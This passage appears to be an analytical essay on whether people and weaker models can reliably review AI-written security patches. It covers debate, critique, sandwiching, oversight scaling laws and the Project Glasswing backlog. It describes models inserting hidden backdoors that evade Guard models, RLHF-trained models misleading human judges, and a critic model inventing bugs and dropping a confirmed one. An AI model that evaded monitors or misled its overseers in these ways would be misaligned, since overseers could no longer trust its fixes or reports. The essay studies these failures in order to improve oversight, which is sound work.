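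However, the unchecked number suggests that people can easily overlook the need for even a simple repair. Almost any developer can write a line that rejects negative numbers, but two thirds of the reviewers did not see that the line was missing, even after a warning. Skill at writing fixes may therefore be a poor guide to skill at judging them. This weakens the comforting view, because the flaw was hard to notice even though it was easy to fix. It also weakens the gloomiest view, because a large capability gap might matter less than whether the reviewer thinks to ask the right question, such as what happens if the number is negative.

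For errors that at least some reviewers can recognise, the most likely of the three patterns seems to be a gradual fall across reviewers as a whole, with sharper drops in particular projects. The evidence for this from human reviewers is thin, and there is none for fixes that almost no reviewer can judge. A better experiment would give the same reviewers unlabelled patches, some correct and some wrong, that an older and a newer model wrote for the same flaws. It would include some flaws that none of the reviewers could fix themselves. The patches from PatchBench would be a good starting point.

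### How accepted errors add up

The number of wrong fixes that get into software depends on how many arrive as well as on how well people judge them. Let *N* be the number of fixes reviewed, *p* the share that are wrong, and *d* the detection rate. Let *f* be the false rejection rate, meaning the share of correct fixes that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the wrong fixes, so:

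accepted wrong fixes = *N* · *p* · (1 − *d*)

The reviewer also accepts *N* · (1 − *p*) · (1 − *f*) correct fixes. Dividing the wrong fixes accepted by all the fixes accepted, *N* cancels out:

share of accepted fixes that are wrong = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The two cases below use invented numbers. In the first, a weak model submits a modest number of patches, and half of them are wrong in fairly obvious ways. In the second, a stronger model submits twenty times as many patches, and few are wrong, but the errors are harder to catch.

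| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes reviewed (*N*) | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share wrong (*p*) | 50% | 5% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 80% | 40% |
| False rejection rate (*f*) | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong fixes accepted | 10 | 60 |
| Correct fixes accepted | 45 | 1,710 |
| Wrong fixes among those accepted | 18% | 3.4% |
| Correct fixes rejected | 5 | 190 |

Each accepted fix is much safer in the second case, but reviewers accept six times as many wrong ones. The volume rose twentyfold, the error rate fell to a tenth, and the share of errors that reviewers missed tripled. If reviewers had still caught 80% of the errors, they would have accepted 20 wrong fixes. To hold the number at 10, they would have to catch 90%, which means doing better on the subtle errors than they did on the obvious ones.

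The 3.4% is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to install a particular fix. An attacker who can search thousands of programs for a fix that left a flaw open has more targets in the second case. But the second case also closes 1,710 flaws instead of 45, and many of its 60 failed repairs leave users no worse off than no repair would have. A failed repair does harm if it adds a flaw, points attackers to the old one, or leads a maintainer to close a report that should have stayed open.

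The reviewer's rejections also become less accurate. In the first case, 40 of her 45 rejections are right, but in the second, only 40 of 230 are. A reviewer who finds that more than four in five of her objections are mistaken has an understandable reason to object less often.

The formula also gives the share of wrong patches that reviewers would need to catch today. Of the GPT-5.6 Sol patches in PatchBench that stopped the reported crash, 41% were wrong. If reviewers rejected 10% of the correct ones, they would have to catch about 93% of the wrong ones to keep errors below one in twenty accepted fixes. The highest rate in the Braz experiments was 81%, for a textbook flaw, after reviewers had been warned and had looked a second time. The comparison is only rough, because the tasks differ and PatchBench uses harder flaws than the average project sees. Still, it suggests that ordinary developers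 reading patches as they usually do would fall well short of the required rate on fixes of this kind.

### Why people miss rare errors

In the second case, the detection rate fell by half. Subtler errors could explain part of such a fall, but rarity alone also makes people miss things more often, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making the target rarer, with nothing else changed, has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

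Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Rarity had no consistent effect on *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else. It greatly raised the *decision threshold*, which is how much evidence a person wants before saying that a target is there. Both affect how often people miss targets. In the leading account, people also give up searching sooner. Expertise made no significant difference to the size of the effect.

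The distinction matters for fix review because the two problems need different remedies. If a reviewer doesn't understand a fix well enough to see that it is wrong, her sensitivity is low, and greater suspicion will make her reject more good fixes along with the bad. If she could recognise the error but has stopped expecting one, lowering her threshold for rejecting fixes will help her catch more errors, but she will also reject more good fixes. An improving model could cause both problems at once by making errors harder to recognise and less frequent.

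A more trusting reviewer may even look more efficient. Suppose that in the second case she rejects only 2% of correct fixes instead of 10%, with detection still at 40%. She wrongly rejects 38 fixes instead of 190, so contributors have less reason to complain. But 60 wrong fixes still get through, because that number doesn't depend on *f*.

Getting people to find rare targets has proved difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues that included forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. This also increased false alarms. A project could try something similar by adding fixes it knows to be wrong to the review queue, though nobody has shown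 that the method works for code.

There are good reasons to expect the rarity of bad fixes to have some effect on review. First, the low-prevalence effect doesn't depend on the target disappearing. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts medical screening images, which stay on the screen for as long as the reviewer wants, as code does, with the brief signals in older vigilance experiments, where a moment's inattention was enough to miss the target. Second, Caruso and colleagues compared targets present about half the time with targets present 1–30% of the time, and reviewers may move from the first condition to the second as models improve. AI fixes for hard flaws are wrong about half the time today, while the best model in the test of routine flaws failed on 10%.

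The size of the effect is much less certain, mainly because of feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the threshold when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, while some experiments without such feedback found no effect. In some sorting tasks without feedback, making one category rare had the opposite result, and people began to put more borderline items into it. A maintainer who accepts a wrong fix may not find out for months, if ever, so the effect could be weaker in code review than in the laboratory. But if she takes each week without a reported problem after a merge as confirmation that the fix was good, this misleading feedback would also teach her to expect no errors. The published average may also be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

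Fix review also involves reasoning that visual search doesn't. A screener looks for a familiar object, usually for seconds, while a reviewer may spend an hour working out what a program should do with a 300-byte header. A reviewer who follows an argument step by step might be less affected by what she expects to find, or might accept each step more readily because the last fifty patches were sound. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets present on 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If this is the main cause, long and repetitive review queues would be riskier than a single difficult patch that holds the reviewer's interest.

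People who check AI fixes are also monitoring a system that is usually right. Pilots and plant operators, who have long done the same with automatic controls, can develop *automation complacency*, which means checking a reliable system less closely than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in 2010 and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Biolo and colleagues cite research in which developers kept over-relying on AI coding assistants despite explicit warnings.

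The condition about competing tasks fits open-source maintainers well, since they review fixes alongside triage, new features and often a day job. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because an operator watches a process that keeps running whether or not she checks it, while a project can require a reviewer to approve each patch and record what she tested. The reviewer can also stop and run the code. These experiments are therefore a reason to worry about hurried approvals, but we can't use them to set a value for *d*.

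A project would have trouble measuring its own *d* once errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of an unselected sample of 100 items, two of them defective. Missing one of the two changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Even in the second invented case, a project that eventually learned the truth about all 2,000 fixes would have only 100 wrong ones to count, so it could estimate the detection rate only to within about ten percentage points either way. Deliberately adding fixes known to be wrong would give a better measurement, but only for the kinds of error that somebody already knows how to recognise.

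## Whether people can judge fixes they could not have written

A model may eventually write a fix whose mistakes nobody on the project can recognise. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

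No AI system broadly outperformed people in 2022, so researchers used a design called *sandwiching*, in which the model knows more about a task than one group of people and less than another. The non-experts work with the model until they are confident in the result, and the experts then mark it. The first trial used answer keys in place of experts. People answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a story they had no time to read in full. With an unreliable chat assistant, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers left out the best performer in each group, who had beaten the model without its help. In a version for security fixes, junior developers would judge patches with a model's help, and maintainers and exploit writers would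 then mark their decisions.

### Why a wrong fix can be easier to check than a right one

Human review of fixes that people could not have written depends on checking an answer being easier than producing it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that people usually find it faster and easier to evaluate a model's output than to demonstrate the ideal output. They also expect that even experienced experts will soon be unable to evaluate models' output reliably.

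Exploits fit the assumption well. Finding an input that overflows the buffer in `store_field` may take weeks of expert work, but a sceptic can check it in minutes by running it. The claim behind a fix is much larger. Write P for the original program and P′ for the patched one:

the flaw exists: *there is* an input *x* that triggers the flaw in P

the fix is complete: *no* input *x* triggers the flaw in P′

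One run tests one *x*. Even if only the length of the field mattered, a machine testing a billion values per second would need almost 600 years to try all of the about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values of a 64-bit length.

Reviewers get around this by reasoning about the code. Fix B checks the length directly before the copy, so the copy can't run with a length above 256. That short argument covers every length, and a reviewer who could never have found the vulnerability may still be able to follow it. The equally short argument for Fix A is that `read_header` now rejects long headers, so long fields no longer reach the copy. But this depends on the false premise that every field is a header, which a reviewer who doesn't know about `read_comment` has no reason to question. In a browser or an operating system kernel, the premises may concern code in dozens of files.

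A single input is enough to show that a fix is incomplete. A reviewer who is given a 300-byte comment that still overflows the buffer can reject Fix A, even if she couldn't write a better patch. Without such an input, she can't tell whether none exists or nobody has found one. A large capability gap is therefore a much smaller obstacle to rejecting a fix with a known counterexample than to accepting a fix without one.

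### How a critic can supply the counterexample

In *critique*, a second model looks for faults in the first model's work and reports them to a person. In a security example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files inside the directory `/safedir`, and it tested whether the file's path began with that name. The critic pointed out that files in a similarly named directory would also pass the test. A reviewer who would not have thought of this can see at once that `/safedir-old/passwords` begins with `/safedir`.

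*Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the first model a chance to reply. With Fix A, a debate might go as follows:

1. The first model submits Fix A and claims that no input can overflow the buffer any more.
2. The second model, which wins only by breaking the fix, searches for an exception. It finds `read_comment` and offers a 300-byte comment.
3. The first model has to concede or contest the point. Suppose it replies that comments never exceed 200 bytes, because the code that loads the file cuts them off.
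4. The second model answers that the program has another loader, for an older file format, which doesn't cut them off.
5. The reviewer reads that loader, or puts the 300-byte comment into an old-format file, opens it and sees whether the buffer overflows.

The reviewer's question narrowed from every possible input to a single one. She didn't need to know beforehand that `read_comment` existed, and she didn't have to trust either model about the decisive fact, because she could confirm it herself.

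*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes a transcript in which a model judged a solution to a programming puzzle. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* nodes, to match a required total *s*. The judge first accepted a wrong solution after checking the examples supplied with the puzzle. When a critic took part, it pointed out that the program rejected only totals below *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With five nodes, for instance, the program would attempt a total of 7, even though the minimum is 9. The judge worked out the bound for itself, built a test that neither debater had run, and reversed its verdict. This success was hand-picked, but it shows that a critic can help without finding the exact failing input, as long as it shows the judge where to look.

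Many AI fixes reach a reviewer without any such opponent. The reviewer sees only a model's patch and that model's explanation of why it works. Researchers call this arrangement *consultancy*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, with human and model judges, in which the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An explanation of Fix A that never mentions `read_comment` would also obscure relevant evidence, even if the model that wrote it had just overlooked the second caller.

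### Silent critics and unsettled disputes

When a critic finds nothing wrong with a patch, the reviewer knows little more than she did before. How much more depends on how often the critic finds a flaw when there is one. Of the GPT-5.6 Sol patches in PatchBench that stopped the reported crash, 41% were wrong. Suppose a critic produces a counterexample for 80% of those wrong patches and never raises a false alarm. Then 12% of the patches it leaves unchallenged are still wrong. If it produces counterexamples for only half of the wrong patches, the figure is 26%. To bring the figure below 5%, it would have to produce them for about 92%.

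A critic is also likely to miss the flaws that the author missed, especially if both are copies of the same model. Using a different model may not always help, since every agent failed some of the same PatchBench tasks. But those agents were trying to write fixes, and breaking a fix may be easier than writing one.

Sometimes the critic finds the flaw but the judge can't tell who is right. For example, a bug may occur only when two parts of a program run in a certain order. If the critic's input causes a crash once in ten thousand runs, the reviewer may see nothing when she tries it, and she then has to follow an argument about timing that she may not understand. Debate theorists worry about a harder version, the *obfuscated argument*, which is a long chain of reasoning with an error that the opponent can't find. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Brown-Cohen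 and colleagues on when some forms of debate stay reliable despite such arguments.

These mathematical guarantees need care when the judge is a maintainer because, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formal analyses of debate treat the human judgments they rely on as correct by definition. The paper instead assumes that a person may carry out a check badly, and it states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If the first rate is 10% and the second is 5%, a wrong fix passes one check at most 15% of the time. Two checks would let through at most about 2% of wrong fixes if their failures were independent, but one misunderstanding by the reviewer can make both fail.

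Some disputes are about what the program should do. If the critic shows that Fix B rejects a 300-byte header, and the first model replies that such headers are invalid, running the code can't settle the dispute unless the project has a written rule. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes, as an opinion, that people concentrate on such rules. It argues that reviewers who can't judge every change can still judge the decisions and contracts that changes must satisfy, because these are short, stable and far fewer. This would suit a project whose maintainers have written down the maximum header length and which function must enforce it. But many security assumptions are unwritten until someone exploits them, and someone still has to establish that each change satisfies the contract.

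A weak argument can also defeat a correct objection. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tested a system in which one model reviews a code change and another criticises the review. In one case, the reviewer approved the change and the critic reported a bug that the researchers later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a vague argument that cited no code, and the final review left out the bug. In another case, the critic agreed with all of the reviewer's doubtful objections and added a speculative one of its own. A judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

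The researchers blame the first failure on a design that pushed the two models to agree. The system at first scored 0.457 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises as a system finds more real problems and falls as it reports more false ones. The three comparison methods scored about 0.50. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to address both failures, the system scored 0.533, the best of the group. Adding a second model therefore doesn't guarantee a useful dispute. The critic in step 2 of the debate above gained nothing by agreeing, and without that incentive, two models may just agree at greater length.

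### When people judge code with a model's help

In an early test on code, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise short programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The training rewarded CriticGPT for the kind of critique they ranked highly. For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote their own reviews. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code.

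CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. On naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker performance mainly to writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. If that is right, a critic model helps people at least as much by being thorough as by being smarter than they are.

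CriticGPT also invented bugs, and more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted comments and more rarely added new ones, so they were mostly doing the easier job of deciding whether a specific objection was sound.

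This experiment used newly written code, so it doesn't provide evidence about triage or fix review. The programs were short, with no other files to search, and people had inserted most of the bugs in the training data. The reviewers wrote comments but did not have to decide whether to merge anything. The experiment is still some of the better evidence that a critic can help people find faults they would have missed, although both the critic and the model it criticised are now old.

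Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, or that an automated stand-in predicts they would. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) got a discouraging result when they tested, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, whether this training makes a model's answers correct or only convincing. In their pilot, people judging solutions to programming puzzles typically tried two or three simple inputs. The researchers then trained a small model with a reward for passing the two easiest tests of each puzzle. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on inputs of their own.

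The training barely improved the programs, but the students approved them more often. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6% before the training, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

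The same could happen to a model rewarded when a maintainer merges its patch or when the proof of concept stops working. A new check at the crash site is enough to stop the proof of concept. Nobody has shown that this kind of training explains the many crash-site patches in PatchBench, and ten students judging puzzles written by a small model are very different from maintainers. But Wen and colleagues also trained a version on full correctness, and it misled people far less often. The weak reward therefore seems to be the cause, and developers can change it if they have better tests.

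In a debate, the model that defends a fix also learns from the judge's approval, so it has the same incentive to persuade. Debate relies on the opponent to stop that model from winning approval with persuasive arguments that lack substance. The failed exchange in *Adversarial Review* is a small example of an opponent failing to do this.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the capability gap between a supervised model and its overseer in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They used Elo scores, the chess ratings in which the difference between two players' scores predicts how often each will win. Each model's general Elo, a measure of its general ability, was its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The gap is the difference between the two models' general Elo scores.

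They then had language models play four games that imitate oversight. One player, the Houdini, tries to get past the other, the Guard. Each model has a separate score for each role in each game, and the Guard's chance of winning follows the chess formula, where *E*<sub>G</sub> and *E*<sub>H</sub> are the two players' scores at that game:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400))

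Players with equal game scores each win half the time, and a Guard whose game score is 400 points below its opponent's wins one time in eleven. A 400-point gap in general ability can have a larger or smaller effect, because general ability may improve attack and defence at different rates. Differences in general ability may also have no effect if a model is too weak to play at all or already plays perfectly.

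Backdoor Code is the game closest to code review. The Houdini inserts a *backdoor*, a deliberately hidden flaw, into a short Python program. The program must still pass its tests but give a wrong answer to an input that the Houdini has chosen, and the Guard must detect from the code that something is wrong. At a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds 10.0% of the time in this game. Their estimate for Debate, where the Guard is the judge, is 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses at random. Their estimates for the other two games, one of social deception and one about containing an AI system, are 13.5% and 9.4%.

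These figures are predictions from fitted lines, and they assume the best number of intermediate stages, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. The 10.0% figure is hard to reconcile with the games that the models played, in which even the strongest Houdinis got past the weakest Guards only about half the time. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked as intended. Among the backdoors that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard.

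That last result suggests that a more capable author doesn't automatically write flaws that are harder to see, but it doesn't apply directly to security fixes. The backdoors each fit in one short program and were often obvious to people, while the hard cases in the 1Password study spanned several files. The Houdinis were also trying to hide something, whereas a model that writes an incomplete patch has usually made a mistake.

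In the game Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often. If security review follows the same pattern, a project would gain more from better reviewers than it would lose from more eloquent models. But the judge in Debate saw only the debaters' words and had no program to run.

A maintainer has no Chatbot Arena score, so nobody can say whether she is 400 points below the model whose patch she is reviewing. A single score would also describe her ability poorly, because she may know the project's unwritten rules better than any model does but know much less about turning a memory error into an attack.

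### Weak models in the reviewer's place

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often use a weaker model as the reviewer instead. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for fix review in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, although the fixes were for ordinary bugs in open-source Python projects. They collected 154 *traces* from an agent running GPT-5.4, each consisting of the patch and the steps, logs and summary the agent left behind. The projects' official tests, which neither the agent nor the reviewers saw, showed that 101 of the 154 were defective. Of these, 76 were incomplete, 9 broke something that had worked, and 16 contained no code change.

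One omission was in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent was supposed to make an option accept only `True` and `False`, and it added a check that the value was one of those two. In Python, the number 1 equals `True`, so the check also accepted 1. The patch changed the right place and included a test, so a reviewer could easily approve it. Yet almost any Python programmer could confirm the mistake in seconds if someone suggested trying 1.

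Guo and colleagues varied what the reviewing models received. Llama 3.1, a small model, accepted all nine omissions in a first group of traces when given only the patch. Adding an organised summary, with the requirements and an unchecked list of possible gaps, made reviewers more likely to flag patches, whether or not they had omissions. Giving them the official test results made them accurate. The table shows the results for three of the six reviewers on 122 traces held out for this comparison.

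| Reviewer | Evidence | Defective traces rejected | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Organised but unchecked | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Official test results | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | Organised but unchecked | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | Official test results | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Organised but unchecked | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | Official test results | 100% | 0% |

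Without the test results, Llama rejected correct patches slightly more often than defective ones, so it reached its 70% detection rate by rejecting most patches, not by telling the two kinds apart. Qwen3, which has about thirty times as many parameters, rejected both kinds less often. Evidence that could settle the disputed question did help. Guo and colleagues call this property *groundability*.

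In a second test, closer to what a critic does, the researchers deleted one necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches and told the reviewers what was missing. Llama's detection rate rose from 7% to 100%, and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. Every objection in that test was true, whereas a real critic will sometimes be wrong. The results with unchecked lists of possible gaps show what happens when nobody removes the false objections.

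A reviewer facing a new patch has no official tests to check it against, so Guo and colleagues built a system that generated its own tests and kept only those that failed on the unpatched code. On 121 traces, it rejected 76% of the defective ones but also 66% of the correct ones. Most of these false rejections came from the weak reviewer, which took over when the automatic checks reached no decision.

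The generated tests were useful for rejecting patches but not for accepting them. Rejecting a patch that failed a test was right 82% of the time, while accepting one that passed was right 30% of the time. Excluding traces with no code change, about 30% of the submissions in this group were correct anyway, so a pass gave the reviewer almost no information. The two accuracy figures are based on few cases, since the automatic stages decided only 36 traces. The pattern is still expected, because a failed test is a counterexample, while a passed test shows only that one attempt to find a counterexample failed.

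Project maintainers can also make code easier to judge before anyone writes a patch for it. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, planted 11 backdoors in a Python program of about 500 lines and had a small model, Gemma 4 e4b, review two versions that behaved identically. In the plain version, the rules that the whole program had to obey were in a separate document. In the constrained version, the rules were beside the code they governed, and stricter type declarations specified which values each function could take. The model reviewed one function at a time and answered a few narrow questions about it, such as whether the code matched its description.

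With the plain version, the model found 6 of the 11 backdoors. The constrained version alone raised this to 9, as did a small tool for looking up the documentation of other functions, and the two together raised it to 10. The clearest gain was on the three backdoors that broke a program-wide rule, where the model found none in the plain version without the tool and all three in the constrained version. In the earlier C example, a comment above `store_field` saying that callers may pass fields of any length would help in a similar way. A reviewer of Fix A would see that the function still doesn't handle what its own description allows, without having to find the second caller first.

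Winninger rightly calls the experiment preliminary, since the whole improvement amounts to four backdoors in one artificial program. Under an earlier version of the instructions, which had the model review everything in a single pass, the reviewer did worse with the constraints and the tool, finding 4 of 8 backdoors compared with 5 of 8 without them. The test also had the reviewer search existing code for planted flaws, which is closer to finding vulnerabilities than to reviewing fixes.

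### Why a weak model is a poor double for a person

The small models failed in ways that people probably wouldn't. In some of its wrong decisions, Llama reported that the official tests had failed when the evidence it was given showed they had passed. Winninger's reviewer could process only a few pages of text at a time, and some of the constraints' benefit came from making up for that limit. A maintainer has years of knowledge about her project and can ask a colleague or return to the patch the next day, so she might gain less from the constraints.

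These experiments also leave out human weaknesses that models don't share, such as getting tired after dozens of patches or worrying about offending a contributor. About two thirds of the traces in Guo and colleagues' study were defective, so it didn't test how people review when bad fixes are rare and they tend to stop expecting them. But a weak model's errors may resemble a strong model's because the two learned from similar data, while a person's may be quite different. That would make people more useful as reviewers than their measured skill suggests.

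The finding most likely to carry over is that a reviewer of any kind does better with a true and checkable objection than with a longer explanation, because this follows from the logic of the task. The percentages are specific to the models that produced them. Only an experiment with maintainers can show how much a critic would raise their detection rate on security fixes.

### Approving without understanding

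The leading AI companies don't appear to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) stated that there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production. Google's system for fixing Chrome may be an exception, depending on how scalable oversight is defined. One agent criticises another's patches before a developer sees them, but the criticism is used to improve the patch, and Google's description doesn't present it as a dispute for the developer to judge.

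Bodkin and colleagues also doubt that difficulty is the most urgent problem. They argue that there will likely be too much AI output for humans to oversee long before experts can no longer understand it. They are writing about AI companies' own research code, but a maintainer with more patches than she has time to review faces the same problem. Spending an hour judging a debate about one patch doesn't help her with the patches she never opens.

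Bodkin and colleagues regard approval without comprehension as meaningless, and their proposal is nearly the opposite of debate. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must explain without AI assistance what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. If they can't, any release that depends on the work stops until they can. Auditors would examine only a sample, but if a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of catching at least one.

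For security fixes, that seems too strong for rejections and about right for acceptances. A reviewer who has watched a 300-byte comment overflow the buffer has enough reason to reject Fix A, even if she understands little of the rest. But a reviewer who accepts a fix because she ruled for its defender on one disputed loader would probably fail an audit, since she couldn't explain why every other route is closed. Her approval is about as reliable as the critic's search for those routes, and she may be unable to judge how thorough that search was.

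## What review costs when bugs are found by the thousand

A maintainer with a long queue may never get to the patch that most needs her judgment. The best public record of such a queue comes from Anthropic's scanning of open-source software under Project Glasswing, because Anthropic publishes a count for each stage between a candidate finding and a patch. These counts cover triage and the whole repair process, but they don't show how long anyone spent reviewing fixes.

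### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, but the firms had reviewed only 1,862 of these. It sent the other 3,225 directly and warns that some may be false positives. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629.

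The table compares these counts with those from 22 May. Most of the May counts come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The number of patches is based on an analysis by the security vendor Tuskira, summarised in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Tuskira found one visible patch for about every 16.5 of the 1,596 reports, or about 97 patches.

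| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported after that review | 467 | 1,862 | 9 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

A backlog builds up before bugs reach maintainers. The models added 91 candidates a day, the firms reviewed 27, and about 13 went straight to maintainers, so the number that nobody had checked grew by about 51 a day. The number of confirmed findings that Anthropic had not passed on also grew, from 1,259 to 4,147. Other people had already reported some of those bugs, but Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed bugs because of limited capacity.

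VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by a company that tracks vulnerabilities, put the total number of candidates at 26,153 on 8 September. Nearly 12,000 of the 15,000 new candidates therefore appeared in the last eight weeks of the period, although Anthropic updates its public records in batches, so the real increase may have been more gradual.

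### Why the backlog grows

Suppose λ reports arrive each day and *c* people can each handle μ reports a day. The backlog grows whenever

λ > *c*μ

and after *t* days it has grown by (λ − *c*μ)*t*. Between May and November, about 21.3 reports a day went out and 3.2 patches a day came back. The number of reports without a known patch rose by 18 a day, from 1,499 to 4,458. If no more reports arrived, maintainers working at the same pace would need nearly four years to patch the rest.

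This overstates the remaining work. A report also leaves the queue when a maintainer rejects it or recognises it as a duplicate, and neither adds to the patch count. The reports are spread across 680 separate queues, which average only seven or eight reports each over the whole programme. But a maintainer with spare time can rarely clear another project's queue, because she doesn't know its code.

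The gap has also narrowed since the spring, when Tuskira counted about 25 reports and 1.5 repairs a day. Some narrowing was to be expected, because patches take time.

Even a team with enough hours on average can build up a long queue, because reports don't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model, one reviewer handles reports that arrive at random and take a random time to finish. If the reports need a share ρ of her working time, the average number waiting or in progress is ρ/(1 − ρ). That is 1 report when they need half her time, 9 when they need 90% and 19 when they need 95%. When a project's maintainers are almost fully occupied, a small rise in reports can therefore double the queue.

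### Two counts of what has been fixed

VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of Anthropic's figure. The ledger lists 7,349 findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown: 4,866 reported, 193 not yet reported, 217 fixed, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

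The two counts are compatible if a patched finding can still be listed in the ledger as only reported. The 217 fixed findings and the 4,866 reported ones add up to 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard, so the other 412 patched findings are probably among the 4,866. Anthropic counts a finding as patched once a patch lands after the report, but it reveals the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. Its current policy is to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. At 3.2 patches a day, that delay would explain only about 150 of the missing fixes, so slow updating of the ledger probably explains many of the others.

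The figure of 629 is therefore the better estimate of patches written so far, though outsiders can't check most of them. VulnCheck found that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but this is weak evidence that repair has stalled.

VulnCheck also asks how Anthropic can report that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real when so many turn out to be duplicates. Anthropic counts a real bug as a true positive even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how useful the reports are to a maintainer, who spends time on a duplicate and gets no new fix from it. The ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck thinks this is because other people find and fix bugs while Anthropic's reports wait. The jump is large enough that Anthropic may also have labelled many old entries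 at once.

VulnCheck also complains that Anthropic has shifted the checking to maintainers, and the numbers support this complaint. Direct reports made up 60% of those sent after 22 May. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans a project and sends the results without human review.

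Maintainers have to opt in to OSS Scanner, though, and can pause it. Anthropic recommends it only to teams that already keep up with verified serious reports. When penetration testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. On those results, false alarms account for little of the work, and most of it is dealing with real bugs.

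### Late patches and shorter deadlines

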